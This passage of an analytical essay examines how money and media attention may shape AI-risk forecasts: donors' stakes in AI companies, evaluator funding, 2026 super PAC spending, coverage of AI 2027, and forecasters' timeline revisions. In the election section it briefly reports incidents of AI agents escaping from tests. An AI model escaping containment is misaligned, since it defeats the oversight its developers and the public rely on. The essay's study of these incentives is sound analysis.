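Most of Coefficient's money has come from the fortune that Moskovitz made at Facebook, which he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are giving away. A larger amount may soon come from shareholders in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff will have $370 billion to give away if both companies go public. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that spending a tenth of this each year would come to roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He said he has "basically no idea" how much of it Coefficient will handle.

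A hypothetical donor who holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 4% of their value every year makes $400 million in grants. If the shares lose half their value, her grants fall to $200 million. A charity that predicted a plateau would lose half its grant, and so would one that predicted superintelligence by 2028. Both budgets depend on the value of AI companies, so both charities have a financial stake in whether scaling continues.

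This stake gives the charities' staff a reason to hope that AI companies prosper, but little reason to exaggerate, because a charity's forecast will hardly affect the share price. The staff also benefit if the donor believes the danger is close. If they persuade her of this after the crash, she might raise her giving from 4% to 8% and restore the full $400 million.

A charity whose funding depends on AI company shares could lose part of its budget if it won a law that stopped companies from training larger models, because the law would probably make those shares less valuable.

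Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. In an online exchange with a critic, he summed up his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He had worried that investing would signal approval of the company, and he discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky around that time. In retrospect, it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused.

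Tallinn's main safeguard is that he funds work that could hurt his investments. His published priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, committees that can veto dangerous projects, and off-switches. The critic thought most of these were too complicated to restrain anyone and might suit the companies well. That objection to the policies is reasonable, but someone trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to fund speed limits.

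Moskovitz's exposure is harder to measure. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled page and so a weak source, estimates that he owns 0.8% to 2.5% of Anthropic and values the company at $595 billion in March 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives a valuation of $380 billion from a mid-February funding round, which would make his stake worth $3 billion to $9.5 billion. According to Longterm Wiki, Moskovitz and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

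Putting Anthropic shares in a nonprofit means Moskovitz can't get rich from them, which removes one motive for favouring the company. But the money available for grants still depends on Anthropic's value. If that value halves, the shares will fund half as much.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer values the pledges at $37.8 billion in total, based on a Forbes estimate that each founder owns about 1.8% of the company. Each would still keep well over $1 billion, so the pledges leave them with a large personal interest in Anthropic's success. It's also unclear when the money will arrive. *The cyberpocalypse is here* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was about to file publicly for a share listing. But staff may take years to decide what to do with their new wealth, and nobody can force them to donate.

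The OpenAI Foundation is even more exposed to one company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of its roughly $130 billion is a 26% stake in OpenAI's business, which it can't spend on grants until it sells some of the shares or borrows against them. Buterin's wealth, by contrast, comes from cryptocurrency and isn't directly tied to scaling.

The Next Web argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing it became stronger. That would be right if shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster. But if they fell because larger models had stopped improving, the most extreme dangers would be further off, and safety groups could manage with less money for a while.

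One argument for choosing to hold AI shares is that a donor who worries about fast progress will then have the most to give if progress is fast, and the least if her worries were mistaken. This works only if she can sell in time. If AI moved from useful to catastrophic within a few months, she might become extremely rich but have no chance to spend the money.

### Whether donors can influence the evaluators

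Donors could also influence forecasts by deciding which groups survive. Anthropic's leaders expect fast progress, and many of its staff probably do too. Charities that hope for donations from these people therefore have a reason to sound as if they agree, and would have it even if Anthropic's share price never moved.

The concern is most serious for groups that measure what AI can do. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims and says these bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the update, pointed out that many Anthropic employees move in the same social circles as people in AI safety and could become major donors to these reviewers. Karnofsky also co-founded Coefficient and is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder.

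METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Several other safety groups had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.

METR's rule would stop a donor such as Dario Amodei from paying for its time-horizon tests, but it doesn't cover every Anthropic engineer who has shares to donate. A foundation that pools money from many donors could also make it hard to tell whose money paid for what. METR could deal with both problems by publishing every large donation along with the donor's holdings in AI companies.

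Coefficient's support for Epoch raises a similar question, because Epoch builds one of the two main measures of AI progress. The new grant provides at least two and a half times as much per year as the foundation gave over the previous four years. A critic might suspect Coefficient of paying for evidence that AI is progressing. But Epoch has also published unflattering results, such as its tests of leading models on its own staff's work. Those results would have given a funder that wanted only alarming findings good reason to fund someone else.

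Researchers could test for a subtler bias by following grants over several years. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". If he is right, groups whose proposals would hurt Anthropic should be about as likely to get grants as similar groups whose proposals would help it. The comparison would require care, because a foundation can also reject a group for being ineffective.

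Transformer is also part of this network. Its primary funder is Coefficient, as it disclosed in its article. Its reporting on Anthropic's money was still fairly critical, and it quoted people who fear that shared donors will produce groupthink.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the American government would eventually have to take charge of developing it. At about the same time, he announced that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, and its fund shares the essay's name. He is hard to classify as a safety advocate or an opponent, since he takes catastrophic risk seriously but strongly wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

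Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI scaling will continue, and his fund depends on it, so he has a large financial stake in whether he is right. This counts against the view that safety advocates privately doubt their own forecasts, because a forecaster who expected a plateau wouldn't put money into a fund that needed scaling to continue.

But he can also profit if other investors believe his forecast. He might buy a share for $100 that will be worth $300 in three years if the forecast is right and $40 if it is wrong. If his essay convinces other investors next month and the price rises to $150, he can sell and make $50 without knowing whether the forecast is right. A persuasive forecast may also bring in new clients, and investment managers usually charge fees on all the money they manage.

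How long he holds his investments would help separate the two motives. Someone who sells soon after each burst of publicity is profiting mostly from other people's belief, while someone who holds for years depends more on that belief being true. Large American investment managers have to report many of their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter on Form 13F, so outsiders can follow at least some of this.

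The fund's filings are an imperfect guide to what it expects, though. A manager can file up to 45 days after the quarter ends, and by then the fund may have sold everything on the list. The form includes US-listed shares and some options but leaves out short positions (bets that a share will fall) and most stakes in private companies. It also lists put options, which gain value when a share falls, at the value of the shares they cover. Someone who added up the whole form could therefore mistake a bet against a chipmaker for a bet on it.

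A 13F also can't show which parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast he is betting on. A fund that owns power companies and data centres can do well if AI companies keep building, even if AGI takes until 2040. It would do badly if investors lost patience in 2027 with the cost of construction, even if AGI arrived soon afterwards. He published the essay and founded the firm at almost the same time, so the dates can't show whether the investments have influenced his opinions.

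### The money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC working against strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), that money came from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

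The main network on the other side is Public First. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its organisations, Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety rules. AI company money therefore funds both sides, and the donors on both sides would lose from a plateau. The value of Brockman's OpenAI shares and Anthropic's ability to make such large donations both depend on customers continuing to want better models.

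The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primary elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the details. The networks spent $21.3 million of that money supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

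Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at $8.2 million. If they and Sledge counted the same way, Bores's supporters spent about $13 million, considerably more than his opponents. He still lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Lasher then endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. If Leading the Future wanted to defeat one candidate as a warning to others, it succeeded, but it seems to have gained very little on policy.

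By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors who supported regulation had spent $48 million during the election cycle, according to figures shared with Curi (2026) and reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. On the other side, Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by Hashim and Irwin's count. The donors supporting regulation included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

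These totals are not final for either side. Innovation Council Action, which also opposes strict rules, had planned to spend more than $100 million. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. That is more than the $28.4 million total, so the two figures must count different kinds of spending.

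Some donors gave to the safety side in direct response to money on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in effective altruism, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He remembered how much influence the cryptocurrency industry had bought in 2024 and didn't want politicians to be afraid to speak about AI. His motive, like those other donors described to Curi, had little to do with a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

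Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. A representative of Conway said Conway regretted donating. Hashim and Irwin also attribute the lack of donations to incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, after which voters were even less willing to leave AI companies alone. Transformer's funding gives it an interest in this story, but the group's own filings show no new donations.

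The November results were bad for the industry. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First predictably called the outcome a crushing blow to the campaign against regulation.

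A super PAC can lose most of its close races and still advertise an impressive record. If it supports forty candidates who are certain to win and five in close races, four of whom lose, it can truthfully announce that 41 of its 45 candidates won. White (2026) makes this complaint in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* about the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, which together spent $250 million. White says they won the races they were always going to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to losers. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

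The results don't show that voters accepted the safety advocates' forecasts. Chow gives much of the credit to opposition to data centres. People can dislike data centres because of electricity bills, whether or not the models inside them are improving. A Democratic victory in a midterm under a Republican president also has many other possible causes. To find out how much the AI money mattered, a researcher would need to compare similar districts that did and didn't receive it, and the super PACs' habit of choosing safe seats would complicate even that comparison.

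### Whether funding followed news of a plateau

None of these figures shows that funding on either side rose or fell in response to news of a plateau. Coefficient's AI safety commitments more than doubled in 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people, and were on course to nearly triple in 2026, when progress sped up. But annual totals can't show whether the foundation became more cautious for a few months in the autumn of 2025, or how much it would have given if GPT-5 had impressed everyone.

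Coefficient Giving increased its AI grants despite the pessimism, which Berger acknowledged in the foundation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026). He wrote that there was "maybe a lull in mid-2025" and joked that timelines seem to get longer in summer and shorter in winter. He also wrote that in each of the last few years, some part of him had expected progress to slow down.

Early in 2025 the funder's technical safety team decided that better models had made practical safety research easier, and that a shortage of money and trained people was now holding the field back. It invited proposals and simplified its approval process, and its grants more than tripled from the $46 million given in 2024. Because the team started this months before GPT-5 came out, the grants it made that autumn may be very weak evidence of how the funder reacted to the launch.

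There is better evidence that funders respond to *fast* progress. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. But in August alone, the foundation committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety grantmaking gives shorter timelines as the first reason for the urgency, and says their own timelines have shortened because of better models, coding agents and AI companies' revenue.

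Safety advocates' largest funder says it is giving more money, more quickly, partly because it expects powerful AI sooner. This supports one part of the accusation against safety advocates, since it shows that a charity can benefit when a donor's timelines get shorter. But the evidence the foundation mentions was mostly public, and it could have learned that programmers were using coding agents without hearing it from its grantees. It also thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive. Only one of its AI teams, set up last year, plans specifically for AI that arrives within a few years.

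Coefficient's second reason is that it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be large enough to use the money when it comes. This reason is unrelated to danger. Coefficient is expanding its grants for global health and farm animals for the same reason, and a shorter AGI forecast would not explain that expansion. The two motives are hard to separate, because the progress that shortens timelines also makes AI shares more valuable and new donors richer.

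Tallinn's giving didn't follow the same pattern. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, even though AI was improving faster and Anthropic was worth far more. This suggests that short timelines don't automatically lead donors to give more.

On the other side, Leading the Future launched in the same month as GPT-5, but its donors must have decided to give earlier, because a group can't raise $100 million in a few days. Its donations stopped in the summer of 2026, when hardly anyone was still talking about a plateau. People attributed this to angry employees, rogue agents and unpopular politics.

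A better test would use the dates of donors' decisions. Federal records already date large donations to super PACs, and foundations could release the dates of their grant decisions, including rejections. A researcher could then compare the months just before and after the plateau reports of November 2024 and the launch of GPT-5. If safety donors had cut new grants after both events and restored them when progress picked up, their grantees would have had a strong financial reason to deny a plateau.

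## Whether attention rewards alarm or scepticism

A striking claim can bring a forecaster attention within hours, much sooner than a grant would arrive, and that attention may later lead to donations, recruits or invitations from legislators. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to shorten their timelines if frightening forecasts get more attention, while sceptics have a reason to say that scaling has hit a wall if people would rather hear that the boom is over.

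### How *AI 2027* got its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate AI research, become superintelligent by the end of 2027 and, in the darker of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had a median forecast of 2027 for AGI when the team began writing in early 2024. By February 2025, two months before publication, it had moved to 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031 when the scenario came out.

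The team kept 2027 anyway, because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and moving the events of a nearly finished scenario would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team was open about this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch-day announcement, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and said they had kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". In the first footnote on the scenario's front page, the team said their medians were somewhat later than the date in the story. Kokotajlo also explained the difference between a median and a mode to Kevin Roose of the New York Times.

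A footnote can do little to counter the impression a title gives, though. Kokotajlo originally favoured "What 2027 Looks Like", named after his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had held up well. His colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and have "27" in it. Even the main alternative, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have had 2027 in its web address. Lifland says they didn't explicitly consider how well the idea would spread when they settled on the year, but he gave some weight to warning people that things could get crazy very soon.

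The title "AI 2027" annoyed some people who share the authors' fears. One reader on an effective altruism forum found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year, and expected the public to dismiss the authors if 2027 passed quietly. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought they were giving up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. Another commenter replied that nobody would criticise the title if AI had changed the world by the end of 2027, and that if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped the authors.

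The comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* contain a longer argument. One commenter said *AI 2027* was clearly meant to raise the prestige of short timelines, and that anyone could have predicted readers would focus on the date. Someone who had worked on the scenario replied that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on drafts before the publicity began. A member of the team expressed surprise that the best criticism focused on the timelines model, which they said had received only about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

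I think the mode was a defensible choice for a story, which has to be set in a particular year. It was also in line with public forecasts. Max Harms pointed out in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that those on Metaculus and Manifold had much the same shape, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. But forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median later than the mode. A group that names its scenarios after the mode will therefore nearly always advertise the earlier of the two dates, even if nobody in the group wants to exaggerate.

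A reader later urged the team to rename the scenario, because people who remembered only the title would think the team was changing its prediction after the fact. Kokotajlo said they were worried about this too. He thought renaming it would give up a lot just to draw attention to something they had said from the beginning, but that they might have to. The team kept the title and, on November 22, 2025, added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Their newer scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title.

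### How the press reported the revision

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model that predicted later dates. Covering the model, the Guardian wrote that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that AI would now learn to code autonomously in the 2030s rather than 2027, and TechCentral.ie repeated the comparison.

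AI Futures Project responded on January 27 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Its main complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old mode with a new median, or with what the new model produced from median assumptions. Such a comparison can show a delay even when the forecast hasn't changed. The forecaster in the earlier example has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030, so a journalist who compared the two would report a three-year delay.

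Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but by less than the coverage suggested. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. The change looks like three and a half years if measured from the 2027 in the title. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029.

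The same four newspapers also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The new model's website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions, which gave later dates, and text beside the graphs identified the assumptions as his. Lifland thinks journalists assumed the numbers were Kokotajlo's because Kokotajlo is better known. The team has since made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default.

Some outlets also made the original forecast sound far more confident than it was. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by saying Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Even in the scenario, superintelligence doesn't arrive until December 2027, and the AI doesn't kill anyone until 2030.

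The authors accept part of the blame for the confusion over medians, since they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. But the front-page note had been up for about six weeks when the stories appeared. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published", but still measured the delay from 2027.

These mistakes are hard to explain as a bias towards alarm, because they made the original prediction look more extreme and the retreat from it look bigger. That mostly helps people who think safety advocates raise false alarms.

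### Whether the date or the correction travelled further

Almost a million people visited the original scenario's website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that the title had made people focus on timelines more than the team anticipated.

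A video about the scenario did even better. It was made by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that also makes films about AI risk. The group had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December 2025 and passed 10 million around March 2026.

The authors' January correction seems to have reached a much smaller audience. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved a month later shows counts of 55, 10 and 7, apparently for likes, comments and reposts. If one reader in 200 liked the post, about 11,000 people read it, or one for every 800 views of the video. Even if that guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the scenario still spread much further than the correction.

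It's less clear that the date was responsible. The video's title, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, doesn't mention a year. 80,000 Hours credits the video's success to factors including a professional film-maker, a charming presenter and a story that people want to finish. It also says the topic "seems to do well by default", since a BBC video about *AI 2027* did unusually well for the BBC and another YouTuber's was eight times as successful as her average.

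The nonprofit's next video provides a rough comparison. It had the same presenter and a similar budget, but its subject was a real incident in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, called itself "MechaHitler". By December it had 2.7 million views, less than a third of the first video's total, though it had been out three months less. That was still more than fifty times the most that 80,000 Hours had hoped for from the first video. So good film-making evidently accounts for a lot of the audience.

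The difference still gives film-makers who want the most viewing for their money an incentive to make more videos about superintelligence. Each hour of viewing cost 80,000 Hours $0.11 for the *AI 2027* video, compared with $0.39 for the one about Grok.

Large audiences may not bring much influence, however. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't yet know whether its videos change what people do. In a November 2025 preprint, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they're right, advocates who talk about extinction to draw a large audience might get more people to call their representatives by talking about unemployment instead.

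### The audience for a wall

Press attention turned to capability sceptics in August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5. The New Yorker sought out Gary Marcus, who said he wasn't hearing many companies report that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's. Wilkins then picked up his comments in a Futurism article, *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, and wrote that Marcus's views had once made him a pariah but that he was no longer alone.

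The article's evidence is weaker than its headline suggests. Besides Marcus, it quotes just one researcher about GPT-5, Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, who said only that it was "possible" the model marked a change of direction. The other support predates the launch. Bill Gates said in 2023 that the technology had reached a plateau, and a March 2025 survey found that researchers thought current methods very unlikely to lead to AGI. Wilkins also concedes that GPT-5 scored better on benchmarks, but still writes that "the tech really isn't getting better".

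Marcus's own forecast at the time, AGI in perhaps eight to fifteen years, was milder than this and would have made a much duller headline. The article omits it, so readers got the most striking part of a sceptic's opinion without the date that qualified it. Readers who knew *AI 2027* only by its title likewise missed its qualifications.

Nobody seems to have published audience figures for Marcus's comments or for articles like Wilkins's, so we can't say whether the scepticism in August reached as many people as the alarm in April. The largest figure for a single item on either side is the 173 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, which was alarming. But a view on X may last a second, while the average viewer of the *AI 2027* video watched for nearly ten minutes.

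Alarm can also bring sceptics attention. When the Independent reported the revised timelines in January, it quoted Marcus's description of the original scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Editors who run a story predicting catastrophe usually want to quote someone who dismisses it, and Marcus is good at providing such quotes. A sceptic who made his living from media appearances might therefore earn more in a year full of frightening predictions than in a year when everyone agreed with him.

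A researcher could measure this by choosing twenty forecasters from each camp and counting how often major newspapers quoted them in the month before and the month after GPT-5, then doing the same for Claude Opus 4.5. If editors prefer alarm, they should have quoted safety advocates more often throughout. If they prefer whichever camp seems to have been right recently, they should have quoted sceptics more after GPT-5 and less after Claude Opus 4.5. The cases here fit the second pattern slightly better, but there are only a few.

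### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics who focus on AI's present harms worry less about who gets quoted than about talk of existential risk distracting the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

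Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about immediate problems such as bias, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To stop differences in writing style from affecting the results, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

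The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The rise in the third experiment could be chance once we allow for the number of things the researchers tested. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate ones were more likely.

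One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the same kind of correction. I wouldn't make much of this. Hoes and Gilardi asked again in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, and the fall didn't recur. They had also registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they should have expected three or four to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if none of the effects were real.

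Hoes's own sympathies don't seem to explain the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises her for replacing "AI existential risk" with "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she was hardly trying to help the people who warn about that risk.

The experiments can't settle the wider complaint, because survey respondents don't have to choose between the two dangers. They can rate bias and extinction nine out of ten each, but a committee with time for one AI hearing this month has to choose a subject, and so does a foundation with one grant left. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the finding as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential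 plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. Congressional calendars would better test the effect on lawmakers. If hearings on discrimination, deepfakes and privacy became less frequent in the months after Coxon's resignation, and members' staff said this was to make time for extinction risk, the critics would have a much stronger case. If those hearings increased along with hearings on extinction, fear of extinction may have helped put the other dangers on the agenda.

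### Amplification without a hidden forecast

*AI 2027* looks more like amplification than deliberate exaggeration, because Kokotajlo had published his actual median before the scenario came out. The team also accepted an even bet of $100 that AI would reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. The bet was cheap publicity, but someone who secretly expected the milestone in 2040 would have expected to lose the money.

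AI 2027 got some of its attention from how its authors presented it. They put the year in the title, and Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland considers a large part of the scenario's success. Forecasters can do this without changing any of their forecasts, by choosing which of their honest numbers to put in the title for the audience to amplify.

Amplification should also mean that revisions get less notice than the original claims, but the evidence for this is mixed. National newspapers covered the December revision eagerly, because an expert moving his forecast of catastrophe to a later date makes a good story. They were much less interested in the explanation that he had moved it by a smaller amount. Editors seem to have favoured dramatic stories, whether alarming or reassuring, so a forecaster seeking attention had a reason to make bold predictions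 but no consistent reason to predict early dates.

None of this can rule out motivated reasoning or selection, because it mostly concerns what audiences heard, not how the forecasters formed their opinions. To judge that, we have to look at how much they changed their opinions when the evidence went against them.

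## Whether safety-focused forecasters updated on signs of a plateau

The safety advocates with the best public records predicted later dates for AGI when progress seemed to slow in 2025, and earlier ones when it sped up in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. Eli Lifland's moved later by about the same amount in nine months. An accusation that safety advocates repeat the same alarming date whatever happens would be wrong about these two, though they could still have accepted signs of a speed-up more readily than signs of a slowdown.

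To check for that, we have to distinguish the forecasters' milestones. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also forecast the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Anyone who compared an AGI forecast made in 2025 with an Automated Coder forecast made in 2026 would wrongly conclude that the forecasters' timelines had shortened dramatically.

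AI Futures Project published a history of both men's AGI forecasts in January 2026. The later figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Change in median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
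| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 to 2028 | Gaps between benchmarks and real work; the pretraining slowdown |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2032 to 2031 | Results of the *AI 2027* timelines model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to that model; "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 to 2035 | Early results of a new model |
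| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 to December 2030 | No separate reason |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster METR trend; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster METR trend |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | New forecasting methods that agreed |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 to January 2030 | New forecasting methods |
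| November 2026 | Both | Superhuman AI Researcher | To 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In April 2026, both men also moved their median forecasts for AGI earlier by about a year and a half. The August figures assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. The team's supporting documents had implied otherwise, though some members were already making that assumption. The change of definition may therefore account for a little of the summer's shift to earlier dates.

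### Disappointing progress and faulty models

Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median from December 2022 until January 2025, so the plateau reports of November 2024 didn't change it immediately. When he switched to 2028 in February, his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the *AI 2027* timelines forecast. They had estimated when AI would master a research engineering benchmark, and how much longer it would need before it could do a real engineer's job. Kokotajlo added that he probably found this convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown".

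That spring, someone asked Kokotajlo whether METR's new time-horizon figures had changed his mind again. He said he would wait for the summer, and that his timelines would shorten if the trend was really accelerating. By August, there was some evidence that it was. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, though he thought a single jump might explain this. A forecaster looking for an excuse to sound the alarm would have cited the faster doubling, but Kokotajlo discussed timelines with Greenblatt, broadly agreed with him, and moved his own median to the end of 2029.

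Lifland's longer forecasts came mostly from changes to his models. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. *AI 2027*'s *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer 30 times as fast. One of its methods extends METR's time-horizon trend, and in one version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

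Under this assumption, the forecast oddly depends very little on how capable AI is today. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches a work month (167 hours) after 27 months, and one that starts with a horizon of one second gets there after 43. titotal thought the forecast gave little reason to expect such a curve, and objected to people making life decisions based on it.

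Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found a few mistakes, which they would mostly fix, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. That claim is hard to refute by criticising a model, since even a 15% chance of something this important would be serious. The median forecast was more vulnerable to titotal's criticism, and in July Lifland moved his median for AGI back by two years, to a later date. He cited corrections to the model and "downlift", which probably refers to METR's finding that month that experienced programmers were slower when they used AI.

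Lifland had also allowed for flaws in his model. In April its two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong. His timeline lengthened in 2025 mostly because he fixed the model, so most of that change shouldn't count as an update on slower progress. It does show that he would accept a correction from a hostile critic when it made his forecast less alarming.

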